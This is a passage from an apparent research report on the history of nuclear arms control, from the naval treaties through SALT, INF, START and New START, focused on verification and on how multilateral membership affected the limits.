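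The naval treaties show that several powers can accept unequal limits on a weapon they all consider vital, but they are only one case, and it had unusual advantages. A navy that was inferior overall could still dominate its own waters because fleets were weaker far from home, which is not true of intercontinental missiles. The countries with the two largest navies also found war with each other hard to imagine.

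This case also can't show that the number of parties caused the collapse, because Japan wanted equality with the United States and might have left a two-power treaty just as readily. It is uncertain, too, how many battleships the treaties prevented. Coe and Vaynman credit them with restraining spending on large warships for more than a decade, but Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 1927 that tight budgets were the real limit on navies.

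### Tests that three powers could detect alone

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. The talks stalled over underground tests, because the tremor from a small explosion can look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded the inspectors as likely spies. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

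That July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans all tests except underground ones, and it bans those too if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It provides for no inspections. Wind carries debris from an atmospheric test far from the site, which is how American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Each side could therefore rely on its own instruments, much as the naval powers had relied on their spies.

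Britain, the third party, made little difference to the bargain. It was an American ally and had already begun testing underground in Nevada, so the talks still had only two sides.

France and China refused to join. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, and China had not yet tested a bomb at all. The three signatories had already conducted hundreds of atmospheric tests. A ban would have made it harder for the latecomers to catch up, and China denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve a monopoly. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

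The treaty lasted despite their refusal, probably because both were so far behind that the superpowers could tolerate their progress. More than a hundred other states joined, most of which had no nuclear weapons to test. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development in the United States and the Soviet Union, which each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground.

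### The treaty almost everyone could join

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and now has about 190 parties. It counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. These five may not help others get nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to acquire them. In return, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, the other members get easier access to nuclear energy and can expect restraint from the five.

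Most governments gave up little by promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, since they had none and no realistic plan to build any. The treaty also assured them that their neighbours were making the same promise. A few states gave up more. South Africa, for example, dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. States that were determined to have the bomb could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. France and China did not join until 1992, although the treaty would have let them keep all their warheads.

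Only the non-nuclear members have to accept inspections. Each declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body. Inspectors compare the records with what they count and measure, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They aim to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

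These inspections usually posed little risk to a state's security, because a civilian reactor holds few military secrets. West Germany and Japan worried more about commercial secrets, and the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants so that American and British industry would not gain an advantage. The inspections were weak because inspectors in practice checked only what a state had declared. Iraq was a member in good standing while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, some of it at a site inspectors were visiting.

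Across these treaties, membership grew as the demands on the strongest states shrank. The Washington treaty, which had five members, required the largest navies to scrap battleships. The test ban let the superpowers keep testing underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cap their arsenals. Membership grew partly because of who was invited and because there were many more independent states in 1968 than in 1922. Even so, no agreement in this period combined wide membership with a numerical limit on the most powerful states' main weapons.

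Article VI was supposed to make up for this imbalance by obliging every member "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Sweden, India and other countries without nuclear weapons had wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to specific steps, such as a complete test ban. The superpowers refused, and the article contains no numerical limits, no deadline for disarmament and no means of checking progress.

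The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty to negotiate disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes concluding the negotiations, but no court can make five governments agree on the terms. The Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled in the eighteen years after the treaty opened for signature. Article VI also does not specify who should negotiate with whom. On the day of the signing ceremony, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting their missiles and missile defences. The talks did not include the other three nuclear states.

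## Two superpowers limit each other, 1969 to 1991

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks that Johnson had announced, and they began in November 1969 under President Richard Nixon. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the negotiations that followed produced five main agreements by the summer of 1991, all between the United States and the Soviet Union alone.

| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked |
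|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (SALT I), 1972 | Silos for intercontinental missiles: 1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet. Submarine launchers: at most 710 and 950 | Satellites and other national technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site; one site each under a 1974 protocol | Satellites and other national technical means |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 delivery vehicles each, falling to 2,250; at most 1,320 with multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles | The same, plus an agreed list of weapons |
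| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The same, plus notifications, inspections and resident inspectors at one factory each |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads each, under agreed counting rules | The same, with more kinds of inspection |

### Defences traded for a freeze

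Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. By then the Soviets mainly wanted the limit on missile defences. American engineers were ahead in radar and computing, and a good defence might have stopped the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. The Americans mainly wanted the five-year freeze on launchers, because the Soviet Union was still building missiles and the United States had stopped adding to its own in 1967.

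The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States started with 1,054 silos and 656 submarine launchers, for a total of 1,710, and the Soviet Union with 1,618 and 740, for a total of 2,358. Each side could add submarine launchers, up to a higher ceiling, only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers.

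Nixon could accept fewer launchers because the United States had more long-range bombers and had begun to put several warheads on each missile, and the agreement limited neither bombers nor the number of warheads per missile. He also gave up very little, since the United States could not have launched a new class of submarine before 1978 even without the freeze. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), talking points attributed to the office of his adviser Henry Kissinger, warned that the Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The freeze limited them to 62.

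The limit on missile defences came out of a quarrel inside Nixon's government, which Maurer describes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). In March 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with a dozen sites. The Senate approved the first phase only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird decided that Congress would not pay for the rest, so he began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. State Department officials wanted much the same treaty because they thought missile defences were dangerous in themselves. In April 1970 the Americans proposed a limit of one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the idea immediately.

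Laird regretted the offer once it seemed that Congress might fund more sites, and in 1971 American negotiators asked for four sites to the Soviets' one. The Soviets held out for equality and got it. Laird's side did win some options for later, because the treaty allowed research and limited testing and let either party withdraw on six months' notice. Nixon had to satisfy two factions at home and one foreign government, and a third government in the talks would have brought factions of its own.

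The freeze on launchers soon made silos more vulnerable to a first strike, because it capped the number of targets while the number of warheads kept growing. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. Neither side can then destroy the other's missiles in a first strike. But if each missile carries ten accurate warheads, 200 missiles can attack all 1,000 silos and leave the attacker with 800 in reserve. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that Schelling, whose ideas had inspired much of arms control, recognised the problem. The United States had deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, four years before the Soviet Union, and did not want to give up its lead.

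### Equal ceilings

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that the next treaty would set equal ceilings of 2,400 delivery vehicles each, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Ford stopped pressing for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles. In return, Brezhnev dropped his demand to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

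It took nearly five more years to turn this outline into SALT II. The negotiators disagreed about cruise missiles and about whether a Soviet bomber, the Backfire, had enough range to count toward the limits. When President Jimmy Carter proposed much deeper cuts in March 1977, the Soviets refused because they thought he was going back on Vladivostok. The final treaty also allowed no more than ten warheads on the one new type of land-based missile that each side could introduce, and no more than fourteen on a submarine missile.

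Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. Each government nevertheless promised to observe the limits as long as the other did.

### What satellites could count

Neither round of SALT sent inspectors into either country. Coe and Vaynman, who argue that states refuse arms control when inspections would reveal too much, compare SALT I with a 1964 American proposal to freeze missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The proposal called for extensive inspections, which the Soviets rejected. American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because inspectors might learn how American warheads worked and what devices helped them get past defences. But the officials saw no other way to check Soviet compliance, so they had no version of the freeze that both sides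 could accept.

By 1972 American satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but could not see the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

The two cases fit the theory, but the missile balance had changed as well as the satellites. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in long-range missiles, while by 1972 it had more launchers than the United States. Better satellites probably made SALT I verifiable, but the Soviet build-up was probably also a reason to sign it.

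Multiple warheads were harder to monitor, because a silo looks the same from space whether its missile has one warhead or ten. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them. Each side also agreed not to encode the radio signals from its missile tests when doing so would impede verification. The treaty banned one Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-16, because it shared parts with the shorter-range SS-20 and American analysts might have been unable to tell the two apart.

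During SALT I, the Soviets gave no figures for their own forces, and both delegations worked from American estimates. For SALT II, the two governments exchanged totals and agreed to keep them up to date. The agreed figures ensured that both sides applied the rules the same way. According to the official American history in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, the United States did not rely on Soviet data to catch cheating.

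### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began aiming SS-20 missiles at Western Europe. The missiles travelled on trucks and their crews could move them at night, so satellites could not count them the way they counted silos. NATO responded by preparing to deploy American missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory, some within minutes.

In the first INF talks, which broke down in 1983, the Americans demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviets refused, believing that inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of weapons the treaty did not cover. One of these was the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that was built in the same factory as the SS-20 and looked much like it.

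American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics joked that the inspectors could demand a tour of a breakfast-cereal factory. The Central Intelligence Agency recommended against any on-site inspections.

When the talks resumed in 1985, the Americans gradually settled on a narrower plan. Each side would permanently station inspectors outside one factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The SS-20 and the SS-25 had identical first stages but different second stages. An X-ray machine at the Votkinsk gate could measure the second stage through the missile's closed canister, so inspectors could tell whether the missile was a banned type without seeing the rest of its design.

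The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that the army opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, warned the Politburo in 1986 that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the Politburo overruled him. By spring 1987 Gorbachev was offering to let American inspectors inside missile factories, which was more access than the Americans wanted to grant in return.

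These two cases don't show whether the technology or the politics mattered more, because both changed between the two rounds. The X-ray machine would probably have achieved little with Gorbachev's predecessors. But goodwill was not enough either, as the two sides argued about inspections until the last weeks before the signing, long after they had settled what to ban. It also helped that cheating offered little reward, since a few hidden SS-20s would have added almost nothing to the thousands of long-range Soviet warheads that could already reach Europe.

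Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles in the range it covered. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to a Brookings history of the treaty (2016). The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the declared numbers at the start, watched the destruction, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. For thirteen years, up to thirty inspectors at a time lived beside each of the two factories.

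START I, which Gorbachev signed with President George H. W. Bush in July 1991, extended these methods to long-range weapons. Under the treaty's counting rules, each side had a little over 10,000 warheads on such weapons and had to cut to 6,000, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. The real cut was smaller, because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry more than a dozen. Inspectors could now look at the front of a missile to count its warheads, though the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The two sides also notified each other when they moved or converted weapons, and shared recordings of the signals from missile tests.

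The Soviet Union agreed to halve its force of heavy missiles, from 308 to 154. It had wanted limits on American missile defences and high-technology weapons, but got very little. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that the treaty was a victory for the American view of what made the nuclear balance dangerous. American officials had estimated in 1980 that 75 per cent of Soviet long-range warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with 24 per cent of American ones. A treaty that singled out large land-based missiles was bound to restrict mostly Soviet forces. Both countries accepted equal totals, but the stronger side largely decided which weapons counted as dangerous, which was just as important.

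### Complaints and real violations

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could privately raise doubts about compliance. Each sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the commission could not impose sanctions, so it depended on both governments wanting to keep the treaties.

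It worked for routine problems. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold extra missiles. The Soviets replied that they were launch-control posts, which later intelligence confirmed. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos during construction, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. In an official account reprinted by Russian Life (2008), the US government claimed that every Soviet activity it had questioned had either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation. But it was defending its own treaties, and it cannot have had the hardest case in mind.

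In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, so that neither side could easily use them to direct a nationwide defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviets claimed it was for tracking satellites, and the commission could not resolve the dispute.

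Reagan declared the radar a violation but kept the United States in the treaty. His government later said that it would not conclude START unless the Soviets dismantled the radar. The Soviets let a group of American congressmen visit it in 1987, promised in 1989 to take it down, and then admitted that it had broken the treaty. The Americans could wait six years because the radar was unfinished and was little use without interceptors. Refusing to conclude START also penalized only the Soviets, since no third country was waiting for it.

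Reagan stopped observing SALT II's limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one of these was the SS-25, which the Americans considered a second new type of missile when the treaty allowed only one. The Soviets called it a modernised version of an old missile, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. Even so, Reagan said he did not expect much growth in American forces, and he signed the INF Treaty nineteen months later.

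Over twenty years, the two governments gained experience in dealing with each other, though never much trust. Their officials came to know their counterparts, shared definitions of a launcher or a heavy bomber, and had a fair idea of which complaints the other side would take seriously. Britain, France and China gained little of this experience because they did not take part in the talks.

### The forces left out

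The weapons of America's NATO allies still came up in the talks. On 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing of SALT I, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov said that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers between them. If the allies built more, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build more too. The United States rejected the reasoning behind this statement. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), in the Federation of American Scientists' archive, includes both the statement and the American reply.

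The United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, so Semenov was allowing its allies nine submarines with 144. That matched the four British and five French submarines, each with sixteen missiles, that were in service or on order. He was also presenting the larger Soviet submarine ceiling as partial compensation for them. The Americans could deny that they had agreed to this, and the Soviets could believe that they had been compensated, so both could sign.

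PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, gives several reasons why Britain and France refused to have their forces counted. Those forces were still so small and simple that they might not have survived a first strike, so a limit might have stopped the two countries before they had a reliable deterrent. Common ceilings with the United States could also have made them more dependent on American war plans. And Moscow wanted to end American nuclear cooperation with them, on which Britain in particular relied. The institute thinks Moscow probably used its demand to count their forces partly as leverage, which would explain why it could drop the demand when it wanted an agreement.

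The Soviet demand to count British and French weapons was hardest to set aside in the INF talks, where the numbers were smaller. In late 1982 the Soviets offered to keep only 162 medium-range missiles in Europe, the combined British and French number, which would have left the United States with none there. Gorbachev made similar proposals. In one, the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* reports, the Soviet Union would have cut its SS-20s to the combined British and French total. The Americans replied each time that they could not bargain away other governments' weapons. In February 1987 the Soviets dropped the demand from the INF talks but kept the right to raise it in later ones, as Russia does today.

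China had no ally at the talks, but it influenced both sides' plans. Laird had justified Safeguard partly as a defence against a Chinese attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, which gave Moscow a reason to improve relations with Washington. Nixon visited Beijing three months before he went to Moscow to sign SALT I. The Soviets wanted to keep some SS-20s in Asia, within range of China. According to *Reykjavik and European Security*, they had ruled out any cut in those missiles before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986. At the summit they accepted a limit of 100 warheads in Asia, and in July 1987 they agreed to remove all the missiles there. Japan and China had objected to being left under threat, and a complete ban was easier to check than a limit that allowed a few road-mobile missiles.

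The bilateral treaty could not work until other countries cooperated. West Germany owned 72 shorter-range missiles for which the United States held the warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap these missiles if the superpowers destroyed theirs, and his promise kept them out of the treaty text. Five NATO countries, East Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to admit inspectors to bases on their soil. All seven accepted obligations under a treaty whose limits they had not negotiated, and it is far easier to get allies to do this than a rival.

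The superpowers could leave other countries' nuclear forces out of their agreements because their own were so large. The 144 allied submarine launchers of 1972 came to about 6 per cent of the Soviet total, and the 162 British and French missiles of the 1980s would have been about 7 per cent of the 2,400 delivery vehicles allowed under SALT II. David Santoro observes in *Trilateral Arms Control?* (Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues, 2020) that arms control began with two countries because those two held most of the weapons. As they cut their forces, the other countries' weapons become harder to ignore. The same 162 missiles would equal 23 per cent of the 700 delivery vehicles that New START allowed.

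The ABM Treaty also benefited Britain, France and China, which had not signed it and did not have to accept limits of their own in return. A hundred interceptors around Moscow could not have stopped an American attack, but they might have stopped a small one, and Britain spent about £1 billion on improving its missiles to get past them. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have built many more interceptors.

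### Did the treaties only record existing plans?

Some critics argue that the superpowers agreed only to what they already intended to do. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group sceptical of arms control, points out that the treaties did not reduce military spending. Presidents often won the Senate's support for the treaties by promising to fully fund new weapons.

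The criticism is strongest against SALT. Kissinger conceded in his briefing notes that the Soviets might not have planned to build more land-based missiles anyway. When the two sides exchanged figures in 1979, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 delivery vehicles and the United States 2,283. A ceiling of 2,250 would have required the Soviets to give up 254, but the Americans only 33, which they could have taken from bombers already in storage.

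The argument that treaties only recorded what both sides would have done anyway is weaker against the later treaties. Reagan said at the INF signing that the treaty "didn't simply codify the status quo", as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. He had a good case, because both sides destroyed modern missiles they had only recently paid for. The case for START I is less clear. The Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev might have had to cut his forces without a treaty, though perhaps not his heavy missiles, which worried the Americans most.

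A government's plans also depend on what it expects its rival to do. The ABM Treaty reflected what Congress was willing to fund in 1969, but Congress would probably have been willing to fund much more if the Soviets had gone on to build a nationwide missile defence.

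## More than two parties at the table, 1991 to 2018

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months after it signed START I, and left long-range nuclear weapons in four countries, with most in Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* (2020) puts 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus, which nominally gave Ukraine the third-largest arsenal in the world. START I could not take effect until it was settled which countries were now bound by it.

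### Five signatures, two arsenals

In May 1992 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, an addition to START I. It put the four successor states together in the Soviet Union's place, so they shared a single ceiling of 6,000 warheads and had to divide the cuts and the costs among themselves. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Their leaders wrote to President Bush that they would get rid of the long-range weapons on their territory within seven years.

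Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were to have no nuclear warheads. The negotiators therefore never had to decide how many Ukraine should have compared with Russia, and setting such ratios is the hardest problem in a treaty among several nuclear states.

Ukraine came close to keeping some of the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, which many of its officials wanted as a deterrent against Russia. The government never had operational control of the warheads, but in 1993 it claimed to own them, citing the energy value of their uranium and plutonium. That November its parliament approved START I on condition that Ukraine dismantle only 42 per cent of the warheads, which would have left it with about 1,100, more than China has today. The parliament also wanted foreign money for the dismantling, and assurances that Russia and the United States would never use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

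Russia had refused to bring START I into force until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a single holdout could block a treaty between the two largest nuclear powers. The United States and Russia pressed Ukraine, and the three countries' presidents signed a deal in January 1994. It allowed Ukraine to observe the transfer of the warheads to Russia and to get some of their uranium back, diluted, as reactor fuel. The United States would help pay for the dismantling, and both powers would give security assurances. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, and START I took effect the same day. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November, after the Belarusian president twice threatened to keep some if NATO put nuclear weapons in Poland.

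The *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the rules for the body that handled complaints, lists all five governments as parties to START I. All five remained parties, but only two still had weapons for the treaty to limit. Lisbon is good evidence that two strong powers can persuade weaker ones to disarm when conditions favour it. In this case, Russia had the launch codes, the new states needed money and recognition, and Washington and Moscow wanted the same result. But it provides no evidence on whether several states can keep nuclear weapons and limit them together. The bargain would also be harder to repeat. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a government offered similar assurances now would have good reason to doubt them.

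### Checking plutonium without seeing it

As the United States and Russia reduced their arsenals, they accumulated surplus plutonium and enriched uranium, and other countries had only their word that they would not use it in new weapons. In 1996 the two governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to study how the agency's inspectors could monitor this material. The United States had opened twelve tonnes of it to inspectors in 1993 but could withdraw it at will. Under the proposed system, a state would choose what to submit but could not withdraw it later.

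The IAEA explained in 2001 that inspectors had to be able to reach credible, independent conclusions without learning how to design or make a weapon. The nuclear powers wanted to keep this information secret and were also legally bound to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help anyone else get nuclear weapons.

Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, sets out four levels of ambition that the participants considered. (Thomas Shea ran the agency's office for the project.) Inspectors could:

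- accept only material that no longer had any secret properties;
- accept material in secret forms, without trying to prove that it came from warheads;
- confirm that an item was a warhead or a warhead part, down to the model;
- follow warheads from the moment a crew removed them from their missiles.

The participants agreed to accept material in secret forms without proof that it came from weapons. Waiting until the material had lost its secret properties could have taken decades, and identifying actual warheads would have exposed far more secret information. As a result, inspectors might know that a container held weapons-grade plutonium but not whether the plutonium had ever been part of a weapon.

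Even this was difficult, because every instrument the agency used could give away secrets if inspectors saw the raw readings, as Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, explains. The participants decided to put the instruments inside a sealed box that would give only yes-or-no answers. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions it had to answer:

1. Is there plutonium in the container?
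2. Is it weapons-grade? (The test was at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.)
3. Is there more of it than a minimum agreed for that site?

A gamma-ray detector could answer the first two questions, since each isotope gives off gamma rays at its own energies. To find the mass, a second detector counted neutrons that arrived in bursts, which come mainly from plutonium-240 atoms splitting by themselves. If the bursts implied 0.2 kilograms of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays showed fifteen times as much plutonium-239, the container would hold about 3.2 kilograms of plutonium. The inspectors saw only a red light if the item failed or a green light if it passed, so with an agreed minimum of 2 kilograms, they would see the same green light for 2.1, 3.2 or 5 kilograms.

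The box directly addressed the transparency–security trade-off, because it could prove compliance while revealing almost nothing else. But the host had to be sure that the box leaked no secrets, and the agency had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show green for everything. Inspectors could try it on plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail, though a clever enough cheat might anticipate this test. Mayhew notes that if the agency supplied the box, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods and might never return it or say what was wrong. The participants agreed that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but they were still working out how when the project ended.

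The working standard was that a diversion of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock might matter strategically, which allowed for more uncertainty than the International Atomic Energy Agency normally accepts. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, and 1 per cent of that is 340 kilograms. The agency's threshold in a country without nuclear weapons is 8 kilograms. The difference makes sense because a few extra bombs add little to an arsenal of thousands.

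Cost doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. One unofficial estimate put the cost of inspections at $10 million a year, while the two countries expected to spend a combined $8.6 billion on getting rid of the plutonium.

By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model contract with the agency. Shea blames the project's end on new governments in both. George W. Bush's administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's was less keen on it than Boris Yeltsin's had been. According to the Acronym Institute, the three parties announced in September 2002 that the working group had fulfilled its task. Shea (2014) writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the new administrations chose to "call it a success, and walk away". Mayhew adds that the project was easy to abandon because it was only a feasibility study. American and Russian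 laboratories kept working on the box, and by 2010 they had demonstrated a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials.

Politics probably ended the initiative, but it is less clear that the technical work was finished. The participants had a method only for plutonium, they still disagreed about when material counted as beyond recovery, and no inspector ever relied on the box in a real inspection. The third party, the agency, had no arsenal to protect and no claim to parity. The project therefore made inspection by an outsider look feasible, but it did not test inspection by an outsider that was also a nuclear rival.

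### Five governments and a glossary

The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have met as a group since 2009, in what they call the P5 process. Des Browne, then Britain's defence secretary, had proposed that their nuclear laboratories hold a technical conference on verifying disarmament. By the time the five states met in London in September 2009, the agenda had widened and most delegates worked on policy. Each government reported on its nuclear doctrine and forces, which made the meeting uncomfortable, according to the research group BASIC (2015).

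The most tangible product of the P5 talks is a glossary of nuclear terms, which the five states published in 2015 after work led by China. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) reports complaints that the glossary borrowed definitions from existing documents and left out vocabulary about disarmament. One P5 official replied that the idea came from the American–Soviet talks, where the two sides had needed a common language. That is true, but the Americans and Soviets argued over what counted as a heavy bomber because a treaty limited heavy bombers, and the five were not planning such a treaty.

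They also explained their doctrines to one another. In 2012 they toured the American centre that handles treaty notifications, and the next year the United States and Russia described how New START was working, so Britain, France and China learned about inspections second-hand. The joint statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) show little progress. In 2011, 2012 and 2013 the five called for talks to begin immediately on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. In April 2026 France was still urging them to discuss a moratorium.

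Part of the trouble comes from Pakistan, which is outside the group. The five wanted to hold those talks in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where every member has a veto, and Pakistan has used its veto. But Hoell and Persbo note that China was the only one of the five that had not announced a halt to production.

The group's own meetings need consensus too. Countryman (2025), a former American official, complains in *The Potential of the P5 Process* that arguments about dates, venues and who should attend have long given governments an excuse to avoid more intensive talks. There were no formal conferences in 2017 or 2018, when relations were bad. In January 2022 the five declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Reagan and Gorbachev had used, but Countryman recalls that each government insisted on adding text that weakened it. Russia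 invaded Ukraine the next month, and the senior meetings stopped.

Less senior officials continued the discussions, and some found them more substantive. For three years these were the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. The five met again in New York in October 2026 and published nothing about the outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

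The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) points out that the P5 process was designed for consultation, not negotiation, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a failed attempt at five-way limits. The record shows that in seventeen years of talks, none of the five governments proposed a numerical limit that the others would discuss.

### New START, with two parties again

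Meanwhile, the United States and Russia negotiated limits without the other three. They signed New START in April 2010, a few months after START I expired. It limited each side to 700 deployed delivery vehicles, less than half of START I's limit, and 1,550 deployed warheads, about a quarter of START I's limit, going by the figures in CISAC's *New START's Final Year* (2025). It also capped launchers and bombers at 800, whether or not they were deployed, so that neither side could keep a large reserve ready to load.

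Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the two sides notified each other when one moved or left service. Each could check the lists with up to 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places such as storage sites.

At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the crew opened its front end so that they could count the warheads under their covers. START I had assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START counted the ones that were really there. (Bombers were an exception, since each counted as one warhead whatever it could carry.)

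If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, checking ten missiles at random each year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in the first year and an 88 per cent chance within two years. The checks would probably catch cheating on a scale that mattered, though they would probably miss a few hidden warheads. Satellites are a poor substitute, because CISAC thinks they can probably confirm compliance with the limits of 700 and 800 but not with the limit of 1,550 warheads. According to the United Nations (2025), the last figures exchanged date from September 2022, five months before Russia suspended its participation.

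These arrangements would become unwieldy among five states. If each state inspected each of the others 18 times a year, there would be 360 inspections in total, and each state would host 72. Britain, whose warheads all go to sea from one base in Scotland, would have foreign inspectors there more than once a week.

### Do more parties mean weaker checks?

The broadest attempt to compare verification across treaties comes from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

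- how many checking mechanisms the agreement has (weight 2);
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (weight 2);
- whether inspections are automatic, or a state can delay or refuse them (weight 1.5);
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (weight 1.5);
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a smaller weight);
- what the agreement provides about national technical means (a smaller weight).

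The table adds the parties and the inspectors to some of the scores.

| Agreement | Parties | Who inspects whom | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I, 1991 | Two at signing, five from 1994 | The parties inspect each other | 58.69 |
| New START, 2010 | Two | The parties inspect each other | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Two at signing | The parties inspect each other | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran, six other states and the European Union | An international agency inspects Iran | 48.82 |
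| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | More than thirty | The parties fly over each other | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nearly all states | Nobody | 18.82 |
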